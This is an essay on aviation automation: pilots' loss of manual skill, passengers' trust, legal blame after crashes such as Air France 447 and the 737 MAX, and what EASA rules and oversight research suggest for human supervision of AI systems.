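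Pilots' skills can decline even when airlines aren't careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for its staff to practise a task that a machine usually checks. The better the machine, the less an extra hour of practice improves results while the machine works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration with invented values, a better machine raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the machine works, but lowers that share from 75.0% to 21.5% when the machine first fails. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the aviation evidence does not isolate this mechanism.

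### The price of practice

Flying by hand can make an ordinary flight less precise, and it leaves less attention for other tasks. In simulator tests by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots who were steering missed far more display failures than pilots who were only supervising. But the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues stayed more focused on the flight when they flew by hand. Whether flying by hand helps or hurts probably depends on how busy the pilot is, which is why both regulators advise using the automation when workload is high.

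An invented example shows what determines whether practice is worth its cost. Suppose pilots unexpectedly have to fly by hand on one flight in 100,000, and regular practice cuts their chance of crashing when that happens from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Practice would then prevent one crash in every 20 million flights:

1/100,000 × (1/100 − 1/200) = 1/20,000,000

If practising on one flight in five is enough to keep the skill, practice prevents more crashes than it causes as long as each practice flight adds less than a 1 in 4 million chance of a crash. That limit is high, since modern airliners have about one fatal crash in 10 million departures from all causes. A few minutes of hand flying in clear weather and light traffic would almost certainly add less risk than that. But if pilots needed the skill only once in 10 million flights, the limit would fall to 1 in 400 million, and the case for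 practising with passengers aboard would be much weaker.

Designers who make sudden handovers rarer can therefore change whether pilots have the skills their tasks need. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes Boeing chief pilot Mike Carriker explaining that the 787's autopilot stays engaged even if both engines fail. At the same pilots' union forum, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to recover from any malfunction by hand, but normally has them use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

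### Simulators and ordinary flights

Simulators are the only safe place to practise handling stalls or blocked speed sensors in an airliner. Advani argues, though, that they are too forgiving and lack the real weather, fatigue and surprise that build a pilot's confidence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues also doubted that simulators were enough. The captains and first officers they compared had four simulator sessions a year, normally with similar content, so the researchers attributed the difference in precision to everyday flying. But the captains' last two sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying, so simulator training may explain part of the difference.

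EASA wants airlines to use recorded flight data to see whether hand flying is making flights less precise, and to adjust their policies. But Advani's respondents said pilots left the automation on during ordinary flights instead of practising, because they were afraid of appearing in that data as "the bad guys". Airlines could reduce this problem by treating small deviations during planned practice as information about training needs instead of as faults.

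Ordinary flights offer little practice in diagnosing faults, because faults are rare. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots practice thinking skills more often, perhaps on computer-based simulators. They also suggested teaching pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubted how much people could improve at watching a system that seldom fails. Schutte's SAFEdeck would instead give pilots regular work on every flight.

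Long-haul pilots need the most help because they have few landings to share. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested that airlines give them more training in manual skills, let them fly both long and short routes, or move them between the two more often.

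## Passengers' trust and the pilot's responsibility

Passengers can't see how recently their pilots landed by hand or how closely the crew watches the automation. They have to trust the crew on other grounds, so what reassures them may do little for their safety. They also expect someone to be responsible for the flight, and the law gives that responsibility to the pilot in command.

### Landing at night in fog

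The most direct evidence on passengers comes from *From Fear to Trust*, a research poster by Wynns and Amir that reports four online experiments. In the first, 885 people rated how safe they would feel in 12 air travel situations. The researchers randomly gave them versions that mentioned a human pilot, an autopilot or neither. The researchers sorted worries that tended to rise and fall together into four groups, including one about other passengers and disease and another about darkness, fog and haze. Mentioning an autopilot made people feel less safe in the dark and in poor visibility.

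Two more experiments, with 1,191 and 1,240 people, used a single scenario, an airliner landing at night in fog. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. People again felt less safe when they read that the autopilot was in use. The effect did not depend on their general anxiety, education or experience of flying.

Passengers therefore dislike automation most in the conditions where it helps most. If they insisted on an ordinary manual landing in thick fog, the crew would usually have to divert to another airport.

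In the fourth experiment, 1,208 people imagined the same landing with a human pilot, an autopilot, or the two working as a team. People felt safer with the team than with the autopilot. Wynns and Amir attribute this to a worry that pilots using the autopilot weren't paying attention, which the team description eased. The estimated effect of the team description on worry was −0.444, and that of worry on felt safety was −0.366, which multiply to a gain of about 0.16 in felt safety. This modest gain is less certain than the main result because the researchers varied the description but not the worry itself.

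The team description is accurate, since airline crews supervise every automatic landing. But it changes only what passengers believe, and their worry has some basis. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, pilots' minds wandered most when the flight was fully automated. A passenger who reads about a team may understand better who is in charge but overestimate how well they are watching.

### Flying with one pilot, or none

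Most people surveyed are uneasy about removing pilots. ALPA (2024) publicised a global survey by an international federation of transport unions, in which 76% of respondents said they would not feel comfortable flying without a pilot on board. A pilots' union release on Medianet (2023) reported a poll of 1,022 Australian adults, 89% of whom said they would feel less safe with one pilot. If the sample was random, the margin of error was about two percentage points. The question is a bigger problem, because people who compare two pilots with one, without hearing what would replace the second, have little reason to prefer one.

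*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, published in December 2025, found that 23% of the 312 passengers surveyed were willing to fly on an airliner without pilots. The passengers' main concerns were safety (72%), cyberattacks (64%) and the loss of human judgement (60%). Of the 15 pilots interviewed for the study, 14 agreed that automation improves safety, and 12 opposed removing pilots entirely.

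In *Passenger Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Airline Operations*, 320 passengers in Spain strongly supported using AI to reduce delays and improve security, but were sceptical of letting it replace pilots or reroute flights by itself. Younger people and frequent travellers had more confidence in AI. This doesn't contradict Wynns and Amir, who measured how much mentioning an autopilot lowered people's sense of safety, not how confident they were to begin with.

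In an older study, *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, participants in four focus groups distrusted the technology and worried about the pilot's health and workload, but some thought they might fly if the savings were large. In the study's follow-up survey, willingness to fly depended on three factors: the state of the pilot, trust in the technology, and the ticket price together with the airline's reputation.

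All these surveys are about aircraft that airlines do not yet fly, and attitudes can change quickly once a technology is in service. In 1938 an American judge called aviation "ultra-hazardous". Americans flew about 560 million passenger-miles that year and 13 billion in 1952. Flying had become safer, but airlines had also worked to improve its image. They put crews in military-style uniforms and borrowed the titles of captain and first officer from ships. The pilots' union published a code of ethics to counter the pilots' reputation as cowboys.

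EASA planned a public survey on AI in aviation for 2026, according to the Romanian news report *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* from Money.ro. The survey's five scenarios include automatic drone landings and aircraft that taxi by themselves, but not an airliner without pilots. EASA said the answers would not decide whether a system could be approved, because any system would still have to pass every technical test. It also said it would not introduce a technically safe system without considering public trust.

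EASA is right to treat reassurance and safety as separate questions, because a measure can improve one without improving the other. Automatic landing makes a foggy arrival safer but makes passengers feel less safe. The two-person cockpit rule that followed the Germanwings crash was reassuring, but its effect on safety was doubtful. Keeping a second pilot probably improves both, since one pilot can take over if the other collapses.

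### What the law makes the pilot answer for

Under US regulations, the pilot in command answers directly for how the aircraft flies and has the final say over it. International rules make the pilot in command responsible whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. A captain is therefore responsible for a landing flown by the first officer or by the autopilot.

The rule gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility. A captain can refuse to take off or can divert, even if the airline would prefer otherwise, and can break other rules as far as an emergency requires. The designer of an autopilot has no comparable authority during the flight.

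After an accident, regulators can suspend a pilot's licence and prosecutors can bring charges. Families who want compensation usually sue an airline or a manufacturer, which can afford to pay. For international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires the airline to pay for proven losses up to a fixed limit, even if no one shows it was at fault. When a court finds a pilot careless, the pilot's employer may therefore be the one that pays.

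### Autopilots in court

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced how US courts, regulators and investigators dealt with automation as it took over more of the flying. Newspapers had long described autopilots as replacements for pilots. In 1946 a reporter wrote that a new model had almost removed the human element. When a US transport crossed the Atlantic automatically the next year, *Time* described a crew who played cards and read books. Elish and Hwang expected designers to take on more of the liability as machines did more of the work, but found that it mostly stayed with pilots and airlines.

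Two months before that Atlantic flight, on 18 July 1947, an army "Black Widow" fighter flying on autopilot at 220 miles per hour hit a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio. The crash killed the Cub's owner, 23-year-old Walter Hyde, who was flying it, and his passenger, 18-year-old Joanne Kyle. Their families sued the US government.

The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and never saw the Cub. The fighter covered nearly a mile in each interval. The pilot said he did not know he had hit another aircraft until he returned to base.

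In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the federal district court in northern Ohio found the army aircraft's crew negligent. Judge Freed held that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" had an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout, particularly when crossing an established airway. The court awarded $10,582.50 for Kyle's death, $6,500 for Hyde's and $2,800 for the Cub.

The decision is easy to defend. The autopilot was steering as it should but could not detect other aircraft, so somebody had to look for them. The pilot also knew his duty and, with the autopilot flying, had more time to perform it. But the judge did not consider how reliably a person can spot a small aircraft from a fast one, or whether the army should have sent a fighter across an airway on autopilot.

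In *Klein v. United States* (1975), the court also blamed a pilot for not using the autopilot. His small aircraft had crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a jet. The plaintiff blamed the controllers' instructions, but the court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence. Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot is normally responsible for using an autopilot, for not using it, for using it wrongly and for acting on its faulty information.

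Manufacturers had more success. In 1959 an Allegheny Airlines flight hit a mountain in Pennsylvania, and only one passenger survived. The families of four crew members sued in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1962), arguing that the crew had switched off the autopilot without realising it because a switch had no guard. Elish and Hwang report that the court cleared the equipment maker, Bendix, because its manual warned about accidental operation of the switch. The court treated this warning as a kind of guard, but an engineer would regard it as a poor substitute for a physical cover, because it works only if the crew remember it at the right moment.

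The pattern has exceptions. After an autopilot fault threw an American Airlines flight into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a California appeal court ruled in 1968 that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. A federal appeal court upheld a jury's verdict against the aircraft maker Piper, because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Such evidence is rare, since a crash often destroys it and electronic faults leave fewer traces than mechanical ones. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers. The argument rests on those lawyers' accounts and a small selection of cases, not on a count of all lawsuits.

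### How approval and investigation point to the pilot

Certification of autopilots for small aircraft has reinforced the pilot's responsibility. The pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly or overpower it. Under FAA guidance from 2011, testers introduce a malfunction and allow three seconds before the pilot corrects it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those times.

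The delay also starts only when the pilot recognises the malfunction. Pilots in the simulator tests by Vreuls and colleagues were often slow to notice that an autopilot had stopped responding. An autopilot could therefore meet the three-second standard and still leave a typical pilot too little time.

Accident investigators also tended to name the pilot as the cause. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed after takeoff, and the official cause was the pilot's failure to try the right-hand fuel tank. The report noted that the fuel gauge had not worked and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used. A 1994 NTSB study found that crew error had caused most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, but acknowledged that such accidents typically involved other factors too.

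Bias may explain part of that majority, but improving equipment would also produce it. Suppose an airline industry has 50 accidents from equipment failure and 50 from pilot error. If engineers prevent 40 of the equipment accidents, pilot error causes 50 of the remaining 60. Its share rises from 50% to 83%, although pilots make no more mistakes than before.

Jerome Lederer, a pioneer of accident investigation, argued in 1974 that investigators should use more specific categories, such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design. Such a category would keep the pilot's mistake in the record and direct attention to what made it likely.

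### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that an operator can protect a machine much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

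Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indication of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank that remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring blockages in the pipes and the control room was poorly designed.

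Elish also gives a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to know about the fault, and investigators had been looking into it for months when the story became public. Elish therefore expects blame to fall on operators mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

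Elish's argument is more about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, than about legal liability. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Air France 447 and the 2026 conviction

Air France 447 is Elish's main aviation example. The BEA's 2012 report covered the crew's mistakes, but also the displays, the training and the mistaken assumption that crews would cope. Many American news stories focused on the pilots, and CNN's story put the known problem with the speed sensors in its second half. Elish's idea fits the news coverage better than the investigation.

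Elish also argues that certification covers the autopilot but not how pilots and automation interact, so when the autopilot disconnects as designed, only the pilot can be at fault. That claim is too strong for today's airliners. Since 2013, US rules have required cockpit equipment in new designs to help crews manage foreseeable errors. The BEA also blamed the interaction between pilots and automation.

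French courts took 17 years to reach a similar view. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and an appeal court revived it two years later. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found that they had made errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

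On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each company €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The fine equals a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter*.

The court's summary of its findings, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four failings by Airbus:

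- It had not provided a message naming the origin of the failure, even after earlier incidents in which all three speed probes were affected.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had kept the failure classified as "major" when a classification of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It had been slow to tell airlines about the risk.

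Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each failing had contributed indirectly but certainly to the accident, and rejected the defence that only the pilots were at fault. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

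The two courts disagreed about what the pilots would have done with better information and training. In simulator research, pilots often departed from a stall recovery procedure even just after a briefing on it, so there is some reason to doubt how much better preparation would have changed the pilots' actions. It would very probably have improved the crew's chances, but nobody can be sure it would have saved them.

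The Standard also reports that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the BEA did, and it is hard to reconcile with the experts' view, which the court accepted, that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The crew had full control for more than four minutes, but they did not understand what was happening, and others had failed to prepare them for it.

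The conviction isn't final. In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court and pointed out that prosecutors had sought an acquittal at the first trial. Air France also said it would appeal. The high court will review the law, not the evidence.

In September 2026 a Paris court also convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people, and fined it €225,000, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). French investigators had found that ice caused false engine sensor readings and that the automatic thrust set too little power. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not correct it.

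### The 737 MAX

After the two 737 MAX crashes, some people tried to blame the pilots. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases crews had not completely followed the company's procedures. The next month Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergencies.

Indonesia's report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its omission of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, the use of a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's response. The House committee faulted both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 under a later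 agreement.

Ethiopia's final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash, published in 2022, attributed the crash almost entirely to MCAS. Both the NTSB and the BEA objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance. Protecting pilots from blame can also hide useful lessons, such as the need for better training in handling several alarms at once.

The official findings on the MAX and Air France 447 therefore don't support a simple version of Elish's theory, in which the nearest human takes the blame and the designers avoid it. They do support the point about timing, because early public accounts of both cases emphasised the pilots, and it took long investigations to establish how much the designers had contributed.

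### Accountability as a safety device

The opposing argument is that a flight is safer when a named person is accountable for it. Someone who will be held responsible has a reason to demand the information and means to do the job, and the authority to refuse a flight without them. Elish and Hwang partly agree. They think it is crucial to keep humans accountable, because punishing a machine achieves nothing, but they want to extend accountability to the people who design the software and the cockpit.

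This can also work after an accident, as pilots' unions show. The French pilots' union, SNPL (2026), joined the Air France 447 case as a civil party because it would not accept that only the pilots should be blamed. The union had an interest in the result, but that interest gave it a reason to spend years pressing the court to examine the design and the training. Unions would not have had that reason if pilots had not been at risk of blame.

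Responsibility alone does not make people more careful, though. Making pilots accountable did not significantly reduce errors in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide problems. For this reason, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA's incident-reporting system can usually avoid an FAA penalty. Under international rules, accident investigations likewise exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

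Accountability therefore improves safety mainly through what it requires designers and airlines to provide before the flight. Four cases show how often they have failed to provide it.

| Case | Information the pilots had | Means to act | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wauseon collision, 1947 | Could look outside | Could steer away | Keeping a lookout was a basic duty |
| Air France 447, 2009 | A stall warning, but no message naming the fault | Full manual control | No practice with stalls at high altitude |
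| Lion Air, 2018 | No mention of MCAS in the manuals, and several misleading alerts | Trim switches and a power cut-off | A memorised procedure, but no practice with these alerts |
| King Air near Denver, 2025 | Only an outline of how the system works | One button to cancel it | Unclear whether any formal training existed |

In every case the pilots could physically intervene. Elish stresses limited control in her definition, but the pilots on the Air France 447 and Lion Air flights mainly lacked information and preparation. Rules that let a pilot disconnect or overpower the autopilot don't provide either. A legal duty is most likely to make a flight safer if regulators ask how pilots will know about each thing they must answer for and when they last practised it.

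The accountable person also doesn't have to be the pilot. European rules require each airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for everything needed to meet the safety rules. That manager can buy simulator time or replace a faulty type of sensor, which a captain can't do.

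## How the cockpit has been used as a model for overseeing AI

People who write about overseeing AI often turn to the cockpit, where crews have supervised automatic systems for decades. Aviation regulators face the problem of AI oversight directly, because manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft. An ordinary autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, but a machine-learned system derives its behaviour from examples, so nobody can trace each of its outputs to a written rule. Software that finds a runway by camera, for example, learns from video of many approaches.

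### How European regulators grade learned systems

In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA sorted machine learning systems by who decides, who acts, who can override and who stays accountable. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that analyses information in the background.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
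|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or work out | Takes every decision and every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Takes every decision and every action |
| 2A | Selects and carries out actions in cooperation with the person | Oversees it, can override it at any time and stays accountable |
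| 2B | Selects and carries out actions as a closer collaborator | Oversees it, can override it at any time and stays accountable |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how much of a task the computer does, but not who is accountable for the result. EASA also considers accountability, which it expects to stay as it is today at its Levels 1 and 2. It says Level 3 will need separate thought.

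Conventional autopilots fall outside this scheme, but they help illustrate its levels. An autopilot holding a heading works much like a Level 2A system, and a TCAS command that a pilot flies by hand is close to Level 1B. Emergency Autoland with an unconscious pilot resembles Level 3B. Airbus's hard limits are harder to place because the pilot remains accountable for the flight, as at Level 2, but can't override the limits with the stick.

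At Level 1, the person mainly needs an explanation. EASA asks for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system reached its result, given in suitable detail and at the right time. EASA treats pilots and accident investigators separately because they need different explanations. At Level 2, the person must also be able to oversee and override everything the system does.

EASA drafted guidance for Level 3 in 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two kinds of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring that a person would have done. Remote oversight depends on the machine detecting its own faults. That is a reasonable division of work, since pilots in simulators responded well to warnings that named the fault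 and badly to faults without warnings. But a learned system may give a wrong answer without any sign of failure.

EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the role they expect people to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately answered that question for MCAS. EASA's proposed ethical assessment also covers the risk of losing skills, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia.

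### Limits on what a learned part may control

Engineers normally show that flight software is safe by tracing what it does to written requirements. For learned software, EASA proposes "learning assurance". The developer must state in advance the conditions the system will meet, then show that the training data represent those conditions and that the system performs well on data it has not seen.

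EASA doesn't yet consider these methods good enough for the most critical jobs. Developers give each piece of software an assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine-learned parts only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data, the highest level it would accept was D. Developers can sometimes lower a part's level because other equipment backs it up, but EASA ruled this out for machine-learned parts.

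Level C, the highest open to most machine-learned components, generally corresponds to a "major" failure condition. Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS as major, and the authorities did the same for the loss of speed readings on the A330, both assuming that pilots would cope. EASA's limit therefore relies on the same kind of prediction that proved wrong in those cases.

According to the blog post, the 2026 draft would relax the limit slightly. If a developer shows that a system makes operations safer overall, the system's assurance level could drop by one step, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. Garmin made a similar argument for Emergency Autoland, and regulators accepted it for flights that would otherwise probably crash.

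EASA's general rules are not final. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, which it describes as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular fields of aviation. The draft guidance on Level 3, which EASA (2026) released in June, was open for comment until 12 August. Some applicants already have to satisfy parts of this framework because EASA applies its earlier concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't cover.

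The Level 1 systems now in development look modest. AVweb describes Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said. Several pilots in the A350 experiments had asked for this kind of help in choosing a diversion airport. But virtually all the pilots in the false-fire experiment shut down a healthy engine, even though the decision was theirs. Such a system protects a crew best if they check its advice against information it did not supply.

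### What AI policy has taken from accidents

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use aviation to show that even highly trained people can rely too much on a machine or misread it. They compare Airbus's hard limits with Boeing's soft ones and conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. On their reading, MCAS departed from Boeing's principle of designing for crews' existing training and experience. They recommend that designers keep to one design philosophy, justify any departure from it, and make the departure clear to existing users.

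This advice suits AI products, which companies update often. A user who has learned what a system will do can be surprised by a new version, as the 737 pilots were. But consistency alone would not have made MCAS safe. Boeing could have described the software fully in the manuals and still let it act on data from a single faulty sensor.

Kahn and colleagues also use Air France 447 to warn about badly designed handovers and about pilots losing skill through dependence on automation. The accident supports the warning about handovers better, because the first officers had practised stalls only at low altitude. At least some of the skill they lacked at 35,000 feet had never been taught to them.

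Kahn and colleagues then turn to drivers, who get far less preparation than pilots. US regulators examined nearly a thousand Tesla crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars over its Autosteer function and changed the controls and alerts through a software update. Drivers received a written summary that they could ignore, with no training or test. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits.

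Their military cases show accidents that such standards can't prevent. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft, and its operators confirmed some of the attacks it proposed. In 1988 the US Navy's AEGIS system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The Army had encouraged its crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy had taught its crews to put human judgement first. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations should review their policies as the technology changes, and that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

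### Oversight by more than one person

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw more on automation research than on particular accidents. Their coauthors include Linda Onnasch, whose meta-analysis described the lumberjack effect. They cite Bainbridge among the work on aviation and industry that first raised these questions. They define oversight as the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by designated people, who intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

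They describe three ways oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they spot a bad output and decide whether to overrule it. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. In the earlier worked example, a pilot's check achieves synergy only if it prevents more harm than it causes and the machine improves on what the pilot could do without it.

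Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight from two slower kinds. Their example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist may correct the report on one patient, a developer may notice that results are getting worse across many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer may order the retraining. Airlines divide oversight in a similar way between crews, the people who study flight data and incident reports, and regulators. In the Air France 447 case, the Paris appeal court found failings in the slower kinds of oversight, including the airline's poor use of reports about earlier incidents.

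This is probably the most useful idea AI oversight can borrow from aviation, because it doesn't require one person to catch every error as it happens. Gaube and colleagues recommend that organisations explicitly assign each of these jobs, train people for them, and record the arrangements in a standard template. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, the double bind Woods described.

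### Keeping people able to check

Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use aviation's evidence on skill, citing the simulator studies of pilots' steering and diagnosis, the FAA's advice on manual flying and the rule requiring three takeoffs and landings in 90 days. Their opening example is an organisation that uses AI to maintain software. Its staff review the changes, but an automatic checker does most of the detailed work. The organisation plans for the staff to take over if the checker becomes unavailable, but nobody may know whether they still can.

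They argue that a plan to retrain people after the checker fails is not a reserve, because training takes time. Suppose an organisation needs one unit of checking skill, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until the fourth period. Its existing skill has to last through three rounds of loss, so it must start with:

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 units

An organisation that has exactly enough skill on the day of the failure will therefore soon have too little.

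Accepting more false alarms can make up part of the difference. In one illustration, staff who detect only 21.5% of errors when the best checker first fails would detect 50.6% if they flagged good work 20% of the time instead of 5%. This is worthwhile only where a false alarm has minor consequences, as an early go-around usually does.

Gan and Gan recommend that organisations name the errors their people must be able to catch, test them regularly without the automatic checker, and adjust practice accordingly. This goes further than the pilots' 90-day rule, which counts landings but does not test what a pilot can still do. It also fills a gap in the AI Act, which requires those who use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people but does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. The numbers in Gan and Gan's illustrations are invented, so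 an organisation would have to measure its own.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An autopilot has a narrow task that its engineers specified in detail. Learned systems in aircraft will also have narrow tasks, because EASA requires developers to declare the conditions for which they built them. But Gaube and colleagues note that oversight now has to cover foundation models, which people adapt to many uses, and agents that take several steps by themselves. A supervisor of such a system can't check its behavior against a short list of modes.

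Autopilots also have long service records. Gaube and colleagues note that AI systems go from development to use more quickly, and that their performance can drift over time. A model that reads medical scans may do worse after a hospital buys a new scanner, even if its software has not changed. It may also be unclear how much of the old record still applies to each new version.

The difference in failure rates is greater. If a system runs for a million hours without failing, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times per million hours. That is 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. Aircraft engineers make up the difference with redundancy and with their knowledge of how each part fails. If three independent components vote, and each gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 uses, two will be wrong together about once in 33 million uses. Three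 copies of the same learned model would tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so voting could leave the rate near one in 10,000. According to EASA's 2026 paper, learned systems can also be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, their data and the model itself.

Airline pilots need licences and regular tests, whereas most people who supervise AI need neither. Training would help, but the Patriot and *Vincennes* crews had been trained and still shot down aircraft by mistake.

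Some of these differences favour human oversight of AI. A person's check is more useful when the machine makes more mistakes. In the complacency experiments, people also checked better when the automation's reliability kept changing. Many AI systems produce advice or documents that people have time to read carefully, while a pilot near the ground may have only seconds. But a checker has to be able to recognise the errors, and Gan and Gan cite research in which people often accepted wrong suggestions from AI.

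Loss of skill requires only that a machine take over work that kept people in practice, so it doesn't depend on any of these features of autopilots. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. Gan and Gan report a study by Budzyń and colleagues of hospitals that introduced AI to help find these growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort may explain part of the fall.

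Late handovers are also dangerous with AI when something has to be done quickly. A person who hasn't followed a task needs time to understand it, whether an autopilot has disengaged or a program has stopped after working alone for hours. The handover does much less harm if the work can safely pause while the person catches up.

Blame can fall on the nearest person even when the machine has no safety role. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran Post Office branches. Officials trusted the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The software wasn't AI, but the case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Kahn and colleagues also report that blame for self-driving car crashes often falls on the software, so the pattern isn't universal. For aircraft that decide and act by themselves,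 EASA's 2026 paper still lists who is responsible for the decision as a question for regulators to ask.
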